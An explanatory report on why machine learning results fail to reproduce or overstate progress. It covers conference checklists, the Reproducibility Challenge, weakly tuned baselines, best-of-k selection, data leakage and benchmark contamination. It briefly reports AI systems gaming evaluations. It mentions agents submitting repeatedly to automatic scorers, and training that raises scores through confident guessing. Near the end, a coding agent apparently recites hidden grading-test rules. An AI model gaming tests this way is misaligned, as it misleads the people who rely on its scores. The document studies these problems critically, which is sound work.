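Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) note in *ACL Ready* that authors often fill in checklists at the last moment. By then they can easily add a missing setting to an appendix, but it is usually too late to train the model five more times and report the spread of results.

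*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who invented the results can complete it as easily as anyone else. This is true, but a checklist can still remind honest authors to include the steps and settings whose absence Raff blamed for many failed attempts. It may well make papers easier to repeat, though nobody has yet shown this by replicating papers from before and after a conference adopted one.

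Comparing conferences with and without checklists would not settle the matter either. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* acknowledges that authors may choose where to submit partly based on what a conference requires.

### The Challenge from 2018 to 2026

The Reproducibility Challenge tests papers by having other people repeat the work. Pineau launched it for ICLR 2018, a conference that posts submissions publicly during review, so participants could choose a paper, try to reproduce its results and discuss problems with the authors before the conference decided whether to accept it. Many were graduate students doing it as a course project.

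The NeurIPS 2019 edition switched to accepted papers and started after the deadline for final versions, so that participants could use any code the authors had released. Volunteers claimed 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Later editions included papers from many conferences and journals.

| Edition | Papers claimed | Reports submitted | Reports published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | Not given | Not given |
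| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 26 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 84 reviewed | A small selection |
| 2021 | Not given | 102 | Not given |
| 2022 | Not given | 74 | 45 |

Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) give the figures for 2021 and 2022 in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, and attribute the larger number of published reports to better work by participants, most of whom were still students. The Challenge received 286 reports across the four editions with figures. Hugging Face's agent-run challenge drew more than twenty times as many attempts in one summer.

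Recruiting experienced researchers has been harder, because replications bring little credit when they don't propose a new method or beat a record. The organisers have tried to address this by offering better places to publish. Early reports appeared in ReScience C, a journal devoted to replications. In 2023 the Challenge moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal that covers the whole field.

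The Challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton University on 21 August 2025. The ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2025* lists a talk titled "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited" by Soumith Chintala, who founded the widely used machine learning software PyTorch. Another speaker presented a test of whether language models can reproduce known improvements in training speed, and a panel discussed reproducibility "of and by language models".

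For 2026 the Challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, with presentations in Sydney in December. TMLR must accept a paper before the Challenge's committee will consider it, and the committee then mainly checks that the paper fits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites successful, partial and failed replications, and studies of AI tools that replicate papers.

A failed replication still has no formal effect on the original paper. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who include several Challenge organisers, argue that machine learning conferences have no proper way to correct their record. Authors can withdraw a flawed paper but rarely do, and the conferences don't attach corrections as journals do. NeurIPS's 2026 handbook allows it to revoke publication for breaches of its code of ethics, but an honest mistake isn't necessarily a breach. Schaeffer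 and colleagues want a separate track for refutations and critiques. They consider the word "reproducibility" too narrow, because a paper can draw a misleading conclusion from a result that reproduces perfectly.

The 2026 track addresses part of their complaint, that the Challenge was less visible than the big conferences. But it does not attach a warning to the original paper, so someone who reads only that paper may never learn that a replication failed.

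### Why the Challenge has no success rate

The organisers have deliberately not published the share of papers that replicated, even after several hundred reports. Pineau and colleagues found that most reports described in detail which results held and how closely, and a single score would lose that detail. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of the 2026 track, likewise states that a paper is never simply reproducible or not.

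This is a good reason not to reduce each paper to a pass or a fail, but the organisers could still count results by listing the claims each team tested and recording how each one fared. Selection is the more serious obstacle.

In the ICLR 2019 edition, volunteers signed up to reproduce 90 of the 1,591 submissions. They chose the papers themselves, and students who have to finish within a term will tend to avoid experiments that need a large cluster. The volunteers produced only 26 reports. Some of the other teams may have given up because the results would not replicate, and others because of a deadline or a bug in their own code.

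If, for illustration, 20 of the 26 reports had confirmed their paper's main result, the success rate among reports would be 77%. The rate among all claimed papers could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the 64 unreported papers would have replicated, to 93%, if all of them would have, and the reports alone can't narrow that range.

Reviewers then chose four of the 26 reports for publication. Pineau, Sinha and colleagues (2019) say in *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019* that they selected for clarity, care, thoroughness and insight. These criteria suit a journal but don't produce a representative sample. In 2022 the award criteria included results that went beyond the original paper, and a method is easier to extend once it works. Published reports may therefore lean towards successes, although the organisers say they value failures just as much.

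The teams also did different kinds of work. Among the four published reports, one team extended the authors' code and another wrote a faster implementation. Teams could test all of a paper's claims or only some. If the main experiment was too expensive, the organisers encouraged them to reproduce the comparison methods instead, since authors sometimes implement or tune these badly. A team that did this might learn a lot about whether the comparison was fair without testing the new method.

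TMLR gives its "reproducibility certification" to other papers as well as replications, so counting these awards would not help. The list TMLR (2025) published in one week of June included both a reproducibility study of an existing method for explaining image classifiers and the paper that introduced NeoBERT, a new language model.

### Two partial replications

One of the four reports from 2019 concerned a paper on meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small tasks, such as telling five kinds of object apart, so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. The original authors had varied the number of classes in each task during training. According to Pineau and colleagues, the team behind the report considered how this choice affected both the reproducibility of the results and the fairness of the comparison with earlier methods.

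The distinction matters because training on harder tasks can itself improve a model. If the new method was trained on tasks with more classes than the older methods were, some of its lead could come from those tasks. Another team could then reproduce its accuracy and still doubt that the method was better. A single score of "reproduced" or "not reproduced" could not record both the matching accuracy and the doubt about the method.

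Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, give an example that is partial in a different way. The original paper proposed models that write explanations of fact-checking verdicts, and people judged the results. Loakman and Lin repeated the judgements on one criterion, coverage. For each of 40 inputs, their evaluators ranked two explanations from the models and one reference explanation. The rankings differed slightly from the original ones but followed a similar pattern, and a fresh analysis of the original data also supported the original paper's main conclusions.

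The main conclusions replicated, but the exact numbers did not, and the replication tested no other criteria. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the reader needs, since someone choosing between the two models can rely on the result more than someone who wants to quote a score.

### Repeating evaluations by people

Loakman and Lin's study was part of ReproNLP, a series of exercises in which teams repeat published evaluations of language systems. Many of these evaluations rely on human judges, which adds a source of variation that code does not have. A new team can reuse the texts and instructions, but its judges will usually be different people, and even the same people might answer differently a second time.

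The original team also has to supply the materials. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a human evaluation of a tool that finds translation errors, with assistance from the original researchers. Such help isn't always available. The paper cites another study that, according to its title, found the reproducibility of earlier human evaluations impossible to assess because of "missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws." Raff also ran into the first two problems.

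*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the fifth round in the series. It compared the results of the submitted studies and, for the first time, added evaluations by language models as a "sanity check". A model costs less than a panel of human judges and can flag a result that looks odd. But if its ratings match those of the original judges and not those of the new ones, that is weak evidence that the new judges were unusual, because the match may only reflect a shared preference, such as for longer explanations.

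## Weakly tuned comparison methods and unreported tuning

A new method's reported advantage over an old one can replicate perfectly even if the new method is no better, because a rerun repeats any unfairness in how the original team tuned the two.

Tuning a new method more than an old one can produce a lead in two ways. First, better settings can really improve the new method, but that gain comes from the tuning, and the old method might have gained as much from the same effort. Second, scores vary by chance, so the method tried with more settings is more likely to get a high best score by luck.

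### Neural recommender systems

A recommender system suggests films, products or articles to people based on what they and others chose before. By the late 2010s neural networks dominated research on these systems. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched the 2015 to 2018 editions of four conference series and found 18 papers that proposed a neural method for producing a ranked list of suggestions.

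The team could reproduce seven of the 18 papers (39%) with reasonable effort. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with minimal changes, at least one of its datasets was available, and there was enough information to split the data as the authors had. When something was missing, the team contacted the authors and waited 30 days. The other eleven papers did not meet the code or data requirements.

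For each of the seven, the team ran the neural method and several simple methods through the same evaluation code. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour methods recommend items similar to those a person has chosen, or items that similar people have chosen. Two others follow short random paths between people and items. For each simple method with settings to tune, an automatic search tried 35 combinations of settings on each dataset.

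The table gives one result per neural method, as a percentage. Hit rate and recall measure how many of the held-out test items appear in the list, and precision measures how much of the list is made up of those items.

| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Its score | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 68.7 | 70.2 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100k, precision in top 10 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
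| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 7.7 | 18.4 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 70.2 | 71.1 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 18.4 | 29.1 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 26.3 | 22.0 |

Only Mult-VAE beat the simple methods everywhere, by 10% to 20%, but its lead over a tuned version of SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was at most 5%. Mult-VAE was ahead in recall, but the two were about level on a measure that gives more credit for good suggestions near the top of the list.

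Some of the other six did beat the simple methods in some tests. NeuMF clearly beat them on a set of film ratings, though SLIM did slightly better than NeuMF there. CVAE and CDL beat the simple methods on some datasets when the list had 100 or more suggestions, which is unusually long. But on one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone had a hit rate of 54%, against 42% for CMN.

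These results show how a field can report steady progress without making much, which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call "phantom progress". CVAE (2018) always beat CDL (2015), an earlier neural method, but simple methods beat both in most tests. Later papers also compared their methods against NeuMF, although it was not a strong baseline.

Their own comparison was slightly uneven. They ran a new search for the simple methods' settings but mostly used the published settings for the neural ones, leaving retuning for later work. A new search might have helped the neural methods a little, but their authors had chosen those settings for the same data and had a strong incentive to choose well. In two cases they had even used the test set to decide how long to train.

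The team also compared each neural method with the best of several simple ones, which gave the simple methods several chances to win by luck. That can't explain much of the result, because a single random-walk method, RP³β, beat CMN on every measure on two datasets and NeuMF on every measure on one.

SpectralCF's recall was 50% higher than that of the best simple method on the data split its authors published. When the team split the data at random, as the paper described, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending popular items. The team asked the authors about the difference and received no explanation.

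Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the work to 12 reproducible neural methods and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them. All 12 papers had already passed the kind of test that earlier sections counted as successful replication.

### Language models, image generators and metric learning

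Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned three designs for neural networks that predict the next word or character. The oldest, the LSTM, dates from 1997. Researchers had reported better results with the other two, recurrent highway networks and a design found by automated search. The team limited all three to the same number of parameters and ran an automatic tuner until the scores stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one model.

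The LSTM scored 58.3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard test on which lower scores are better, compared with 59.7 for the automated design and 62.2 for the highway network. It also won on a second dataset and tied with the highway network on a third. Retuning had improved the highway network only from 65.4 to 62.2, while the LSTM's 58.3 compares with 69.0 for an earlier LSTM of similar size. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more heavily, which is hard to avoid while developing a method.

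A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce images by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of seven GAN versions on each of four datasets, then retrained each version 50 times with its best settings. Most versions could reach similar scores, and a worse version with a lot of tuning could beat a better one with little.

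"Are GANs Created Equal?" found no evidence that any version of the GAN it tested consistently beat an early one from 2014, the non-saturating GAN. This seems a little too strong, because a later version, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average score on all four datasets, though only barely on one.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that someone can use a photograph of a bird to find photographs of the same species. Many papers had reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned 14 methods with 50 search steps each, kept the test set out of the search, and averaged results over ten training runs.

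On bird photographs, the 2006 method scored highest by one common measure, with 68.1%. On cars it scored 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method. On products it scored 73.1%, compared with 76.2%. The newer methods did improve results on two of the three datasets, but only by three or four points.

Some of the low scores for the old methods seem to have come from a 2016 paper. Its code used only a small part of the available image pairs and set a key parameter for one old method about ten times too high. Most later authors copied the numbers instead of running the old methods themselves. The new and old methods were also sometimes built on different networks. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network for its own method and compared it with methods built on an older one. Before any metric learning, the newer network scored 48.7% on the bird images, and the older one scored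 41.1%.

### How common weak comparisons are

None of these studies gives a rate for machine learning in general, because researchers tend to retune methods in fields where they already suspect a problem. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, come closer to a general rate, but only for one field. They reviewed 76 papers that use machine learning to solve fluid equations and report beating a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

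The rate of false conclusions may be lower than this rate of unfair comparisons, because some of the 60 methods might also have won a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs that researchers leave negative results out of their papers or don't publish them.

Readers often can't tell whether a comparison was fair. In Pineau's survey of 50 reinforcement learning papers, 90% gave all the settings for the new method but only 60% did so for the comparison methods, so at least 30% fully documented their own method but not the comparison methods. Even papers that gave all the settings may have tuned the comparison methods poorly, since a paper can simply list the defaults. Pineau and Sinha add that only 10% of the papers used any kind of held-out test set.

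### Which recent gains survived

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW is the standard one for language models, and developers of new optimisers have often reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. On models with up to about half a billion parameters, they varied one setting at a time until no change improved the result. They then used the pattern in those results to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

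Several of the earlier papers had used the same recipe for AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the new optimisers were supposed to give. No other optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a fully tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast on small models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

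A factor of 1.1 means about 9% less training data for the same result, which would be a useful saving in a large run. But Wen and colleagues measured the saving in data, not time, and each step of these optimisers can take up to 10% longer, so the time saved could be close to zero. The developers of at least one large model, Kimi K2, have nevertheless used a version of Muon.

Studies that carefully retune optimisers can still rank them differently. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimisers outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update) and partly to different learning rates. Both teams may be right about the conditions they tested.

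*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested small models that developers had trained further to solve mathematics problems. One popular test, the 2024 edition of the American mathematics contest AIME, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The team used the same software for every model, chose the best settings for each and averaged ten runs. The table shows accuracy before and after the extra training, in per cent.

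| Trained model | Type of training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised, on worked solutions | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

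The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15%, but the retest found no significant gain for those models, or for STILL-3 and Light-R1. Among the models that started from a version of DeepSeek's R1, Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with solid improvements. The difference between DeepScaleR and FastCuRL is small, though. FastCuRL came close to it on both contests and scored slightly higher on three of the other four tests.

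Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. Even then, it usually helped less than ordinary instruction tuning. Open Reasoner Zero was an exception and beat the instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests. Supervised training on worked solutions from larger models produced the most dependable gains.

Reporting too low a score before training exaggerates the gain, just as using a weakly tuned comparison method does. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below what other evaluations had found for the same model. One paper reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test even when trained with random rewards. That paper put the starting score at about 49%, while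 Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. With a starting score of 64.3%, the gain would be about six points.

That arithmetic mixes two evaluations. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without retesting the trained models, which nobody had released as far as they knew. A commenter on the forum version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, objected that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount. The commenter concluded that the seven papers had provided too little evidence. That is a weaker criticism than saying they were wrong, and it seems fairer.

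*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that training can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning, because the model may confidently guess at questions it used to refuse to answer and get some right.

### The best of k equally good variants

Suppose a team tries k variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true value μ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, from causes such as the random start of training. The expected score of the best variant is

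E[best] = μ + σ · m(k), with m(k) = k ∫ z · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. All k values fall below z with probability Φ(z)^k. Differentiating this gives k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1), the density of the highest value, and the integral is its mean. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

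| Variants tried (k) | m(k) | Expected excess over the true value | Chance of beating an equally good rival tried once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points | 99.9% |

The last column can be calculated without the integral because each of k + 1 equally good entries is equally likely to come first. The best of the team's k variants therefore beats the single rival with probability k / (k + 1).

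Ten trials already produce almost half the excess of a thousand, so a team can mislead itself with a week of informal attempts. The excess keeps growing slowly for anyone who can run far more trials, including AI agents that submit repeatedly to an automatic scorer.

Two of the assumptions make the excess look larger than it usually is. The variants' errors are rarely independent. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(k), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the figures in the table. The variants also usually differ in quality, in which case the best score partly reflects a real advantage.

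Melis and colleagues retrained the winning settings from their searches. The original validation scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average of the retrained runs. The best of a thousand equally good settings would have been 3.2 standard deviations better. The smaller gap is roughly what the best of four would give, presumably because only a few of the settings were good enough to compete.

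Selective reporting also affects public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it had let a few companies test several models privately and withhold the weaker scores. Meta tested 27 private models before releasing Llama 4. (Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.)

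If those 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard deviations too high. They probably weren't equally good. A company can reasonably test several versions to find the best one, but publishing the same score it used to pick the winner tends to overstate how good that version is.

### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Authors could report how many variants they tried and how much the scores varied, so that readers could estimate how much of the best score was due to luck. Lucic and colleagues recommend showing how the best score depends on the tuning budget, so that readers can see whether a method wins only after heavy tuning. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private models each company can have at a time, for example to three.

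However, the number of trials is hard to determine, because a count of the final automatic search leaves out months of informal attempts during the method's development. The correction is also rough. With 1,500 trials, the formula would have overstated the luck that Melis and colleagues measured by more than a factor of three.

Giving each method the same tuning budget makes the comparison fairer. If two methods get the same number of trials and their scores are equally noisy, luck raises both scores by the same amount on average, although both published scores will still be too high.

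Each method also needs its own search for good settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things that a fair test of AdamW should tune, from the learning rate to the batch size, and warns that copying AdamW's settings to another optimiser can put that optimiser at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues found that weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) suggests distinguishing between a method's best result in its own search and its result with settings transferred by a published rule.

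Even when each method gets its own search, it isn't obvious what counts as equal tuning. A hundred trials cover the possible values of three settings much more thoroughly than those of ten, so methods with fewer settings have an advantage. Lucic and colleagues consider this fair because methods with more settings are also harder for users to tune. A popular method may also benefit from years of tuning by other people, and a new one from its inventors' intuition about which values to try.

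Once a team has fixed its choice of variant, scoring it on a fresh test set removes the luck that came from choosing on the old one. The 2025 contest was a fresh test for models that developers had been comparing on the 2024 contest. LIMR's ten-point gain in 2024 became a loss of about one point in 2025, and a similar model, Oat-Zero, went from a seven-point gain to almost none. Each contest has 30 questions, so neither case is conclusive alone, but Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same pattern in several models trained with reinforcement learning.

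Testing on new data doesn't fix an unfair comparison, because a badly tuned comparison method will score lower on the new test set for the same reason it did on the old one. The new test set also stops being fresh once researchers use scores on it to choose between methods.

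## Data leakage and reused test sets

A fresh test set helps only if no information from it has leaked into training. Leakage makes the score too high, even if the researchers tuned the comparison methods fairly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, gathered evidence of how often leakage happens in sciences that use machine learning, such as medicine, genetics and political science.

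### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 22 papers that had documented leakage in particular fields. These covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan call a lower bound. Different fields have different names for the same error, which makes a systematic search difficult, and most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code.

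By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 affected papers. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post on the two researchers' blog, AI Snake Oil, suggests that this is a vast underestimate. Another post, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, mentions a prominent example, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

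Of the 41 reviews, 20 also give the number of papers they examined, so we can calculate a rate. Together, these 20 found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% to 100% across reviews. One review of legal research supplied 156 of the 560 papers, and without it the overall share is 48%. Reviewers probably looked where they already suspected leakage, so the rate for all science that uses machine learning may be lower.

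The counts also depend on judgement. The study's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the 2024 list counts only 16 of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. In the table, a feature is any piece of information the model uses to make a prediction.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
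| No test set | A team reports accuracy on the same patients it used for training |
| Processing the data before splitting it | A team copies rare cases to balance the data, then splits it, so copies of one case land in both sets |
| Choosing features before splitting the data | A team picks the genes that best predict illness in all patients, including the test patients |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in the training set and the test set |
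| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the drugs a patient takes for it |
| Information from the future | A team trains a model on data from 2015 and tests it on events from 2010 |
| Related cases | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, though the model is for new patients |
| Biased test set | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest |

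The last type, biased test sets, is leakage only in a loose sense, because no information has to pass from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates scores. Including it hardly changes the tally, since only one review, covering three papers, lists biased test sets as the sole problem.

### How the order of the steps inflates a score

Suppose a team has blood samples from 100 patients, half of whom later relapsed. It measures 1,000 markers, each either present or absent and none related to relapse. On average, a marker will match the outcome in 50 patients, but the best of the 1,000 will match in about 66, just as the best of many equally good variants gets a lucky score.

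If the team picks this marker using all 100 patients before setting aside 20 as a test set, the marker will on average match the outcome in 66% of the test patients too, because they are a random sample of the same 100. A majority vote among the 21 best markers would be right for about 87% of the test patients. Both rules would be right half the time on new patients.

If the team splits the data first and searches only the 80 training patients, the best marker will match in about 68% of them but in only 50% of the test patients. The team can then see that the marker predicts no better than chance.

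Filling in missing values can leak even more. Suppose some readings of another useless marker are missing. Before splitting the data, the team fills each gap with the average for patients with the same outcome, which is 5.2 for those who relapsed and 4.8 for the others, so each filled-in value reveals the patient's outcome. A model that learns this will correctly classify every patient with a filled-in value and about half of the rest, so it will score 60% if a fifth of the values are missing and 97.5% if 95% are. Filling every gap with one overall average would leak much less, because every filled-in value would be the same.

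### Predicting civil wars

Something similar happened in the civil war studies mentioned earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for recent papers on predicting civil war and found 124. They kept the 12 that made such predictions, evaluated them on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12, all published in leading journals, contained leakage. These were also the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.

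Muchlinski and colleagues, Colaresi and Mahmood, and Wang report the chance that the model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace, so guessing scores 0.5. Kaufman and colleagues report accuracy. The table shows each study's best complex model and best logistic regression after correction, with figures from the preprint.

| Study | Model | Published | Rerun | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
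| Muchlinski and colleagues | Complex | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Complex | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | Complex | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Complex | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

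Muchlinski and colleagues used a test set in which more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using software that based its estimates partly on the outcome, war or peace. For one important variable, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, the recorded values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all.

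The complex model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn to associate a narrow range of values with peace. Logistic regression can only treat higher values as raising or lowering the risk, so it gained less from the leak.

Colaresi and Mahmood reused the filled-in data, as did Wang. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by giving their models features that recorded the wars themselves, such as the number of civil wars in progress. They also compared their models with a weak baseline, always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Predicting the same outcome as the year before is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models did better.

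The corrections show that almost all the evidence for a large advantage for complex models came from leakage, but they don't prove that complex models can never do better at this task. The first study's test set is missing nearly all its values, and Kapoor and Narayanan had to use different software to fill them in, so the corrected scores are weak evidence of how either model would do with good data. In Wang's study, the complex model kept a lead of 0.01, but it fell behind by 0.03 when the test used only later years.

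### Why a rerun repeats the error

When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the code, the complex models came within 0.01 of their published scores in all four studies, because a rerun repeats the original steps on the original data. In the two studies that reused the filled-in data, the leak was in the file before the code ran. A reimplementation could also repeat the error if the paper's instructions for filling in missing values don't include keeping the test data separate.

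Two published critiques of the study by Muchlinski and colleagues described other problems but missed the data leak, and one of them, by Wang, relied on the leaky data. Muchlinski and colleagues replied with revised code that still contained the leak.

Sharing code and data was still essential, because none of the four errors was visible in the papers' text. Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct, so a flawed analysis fails their standard even if anyone can rerun it.

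They also propose a 21-question form on which authors would explain how they kept the test data separate, why each feature is legitimate and whether the test cases match the claim. They found that the form would have exposed all four errors, but they already knew what to look for. Authors who don't suspect a leak may answer less carefully, as many did with the conference checklists.

### Test questions in the training text

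Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, and that text can include the questions and answers of public tests. One way to measure the effect on scores is to write new, equally hard questions and see whether models score lower on them.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new test set made to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from AI. When others saw one new problem among four old ones, they picked it out 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

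Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drops were consistent across the Phi and Mistral families, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the old problems. But even the models with large drops could solve many new problems, so their published scores were too high but not meaningless.

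Testing a model on new questions in the same style can miss some leakage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for problems that matched test questions in substance but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces test. The standard filters for removing test questions look mostly for matching text, and all of them combined removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and under 1% of the MBPP matches.

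The team then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Reworded questions made up about 4 in 10,000 training examples, which is the team's estimate of the natural rate. Scores on the other half of the test rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on newly written questions of the same kind would probably rise by a similar amount, so a comparison like the one by Zhang and colleagues would not detect the effect.

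The size of the effect in real models is less certain. The team found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data, so it used the duplication rate from other tests and generated the rewordings itself. Scores on a related test of detective stories did not rise, which suggests that the gain was narrow. But Olmo 3 was already near chance on that test, so the test might have missed a real improvement.

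*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looks for more direct evidence by giving each of four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test with the official answers, and one also copied a spelling mistake from the test.

The table shows how many problems each model wrote out from HumanEval, another programming test. It also shows each model's average score on 20 tests, before and after marking every leaked question wrong.

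| Base model | HumanEval problems written out | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Marking leaked questions wrong drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it assumes that the model could not have solved any of them unaided, which is surely too harsh. ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K and scored 91.2% on it. On the questions it did not recite, it was right about 86% of the time. If ERNIE had not trained on those questions, leakage raised its GSM8K score by about five points, whereas the correction removes 74. But it may have trained on some of them, because a model can't always recite what it trained on. ERNIE would lose first place if leakage accounted for about a third of the 16.6 points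 that the correction removes from its average. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from these data.

The same paper reports signs of leakage in a coding agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agent stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden grading tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Its score also fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the tasks' requirements or starting code were altered. That drop is weaker evidence of leakage because the altered tasks may be harder, and because the original tasks come from DeepSWE, whose makers wrote them from scratch to limit leakage, according to the research group Epoch AI.

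### SWE-bench Verified

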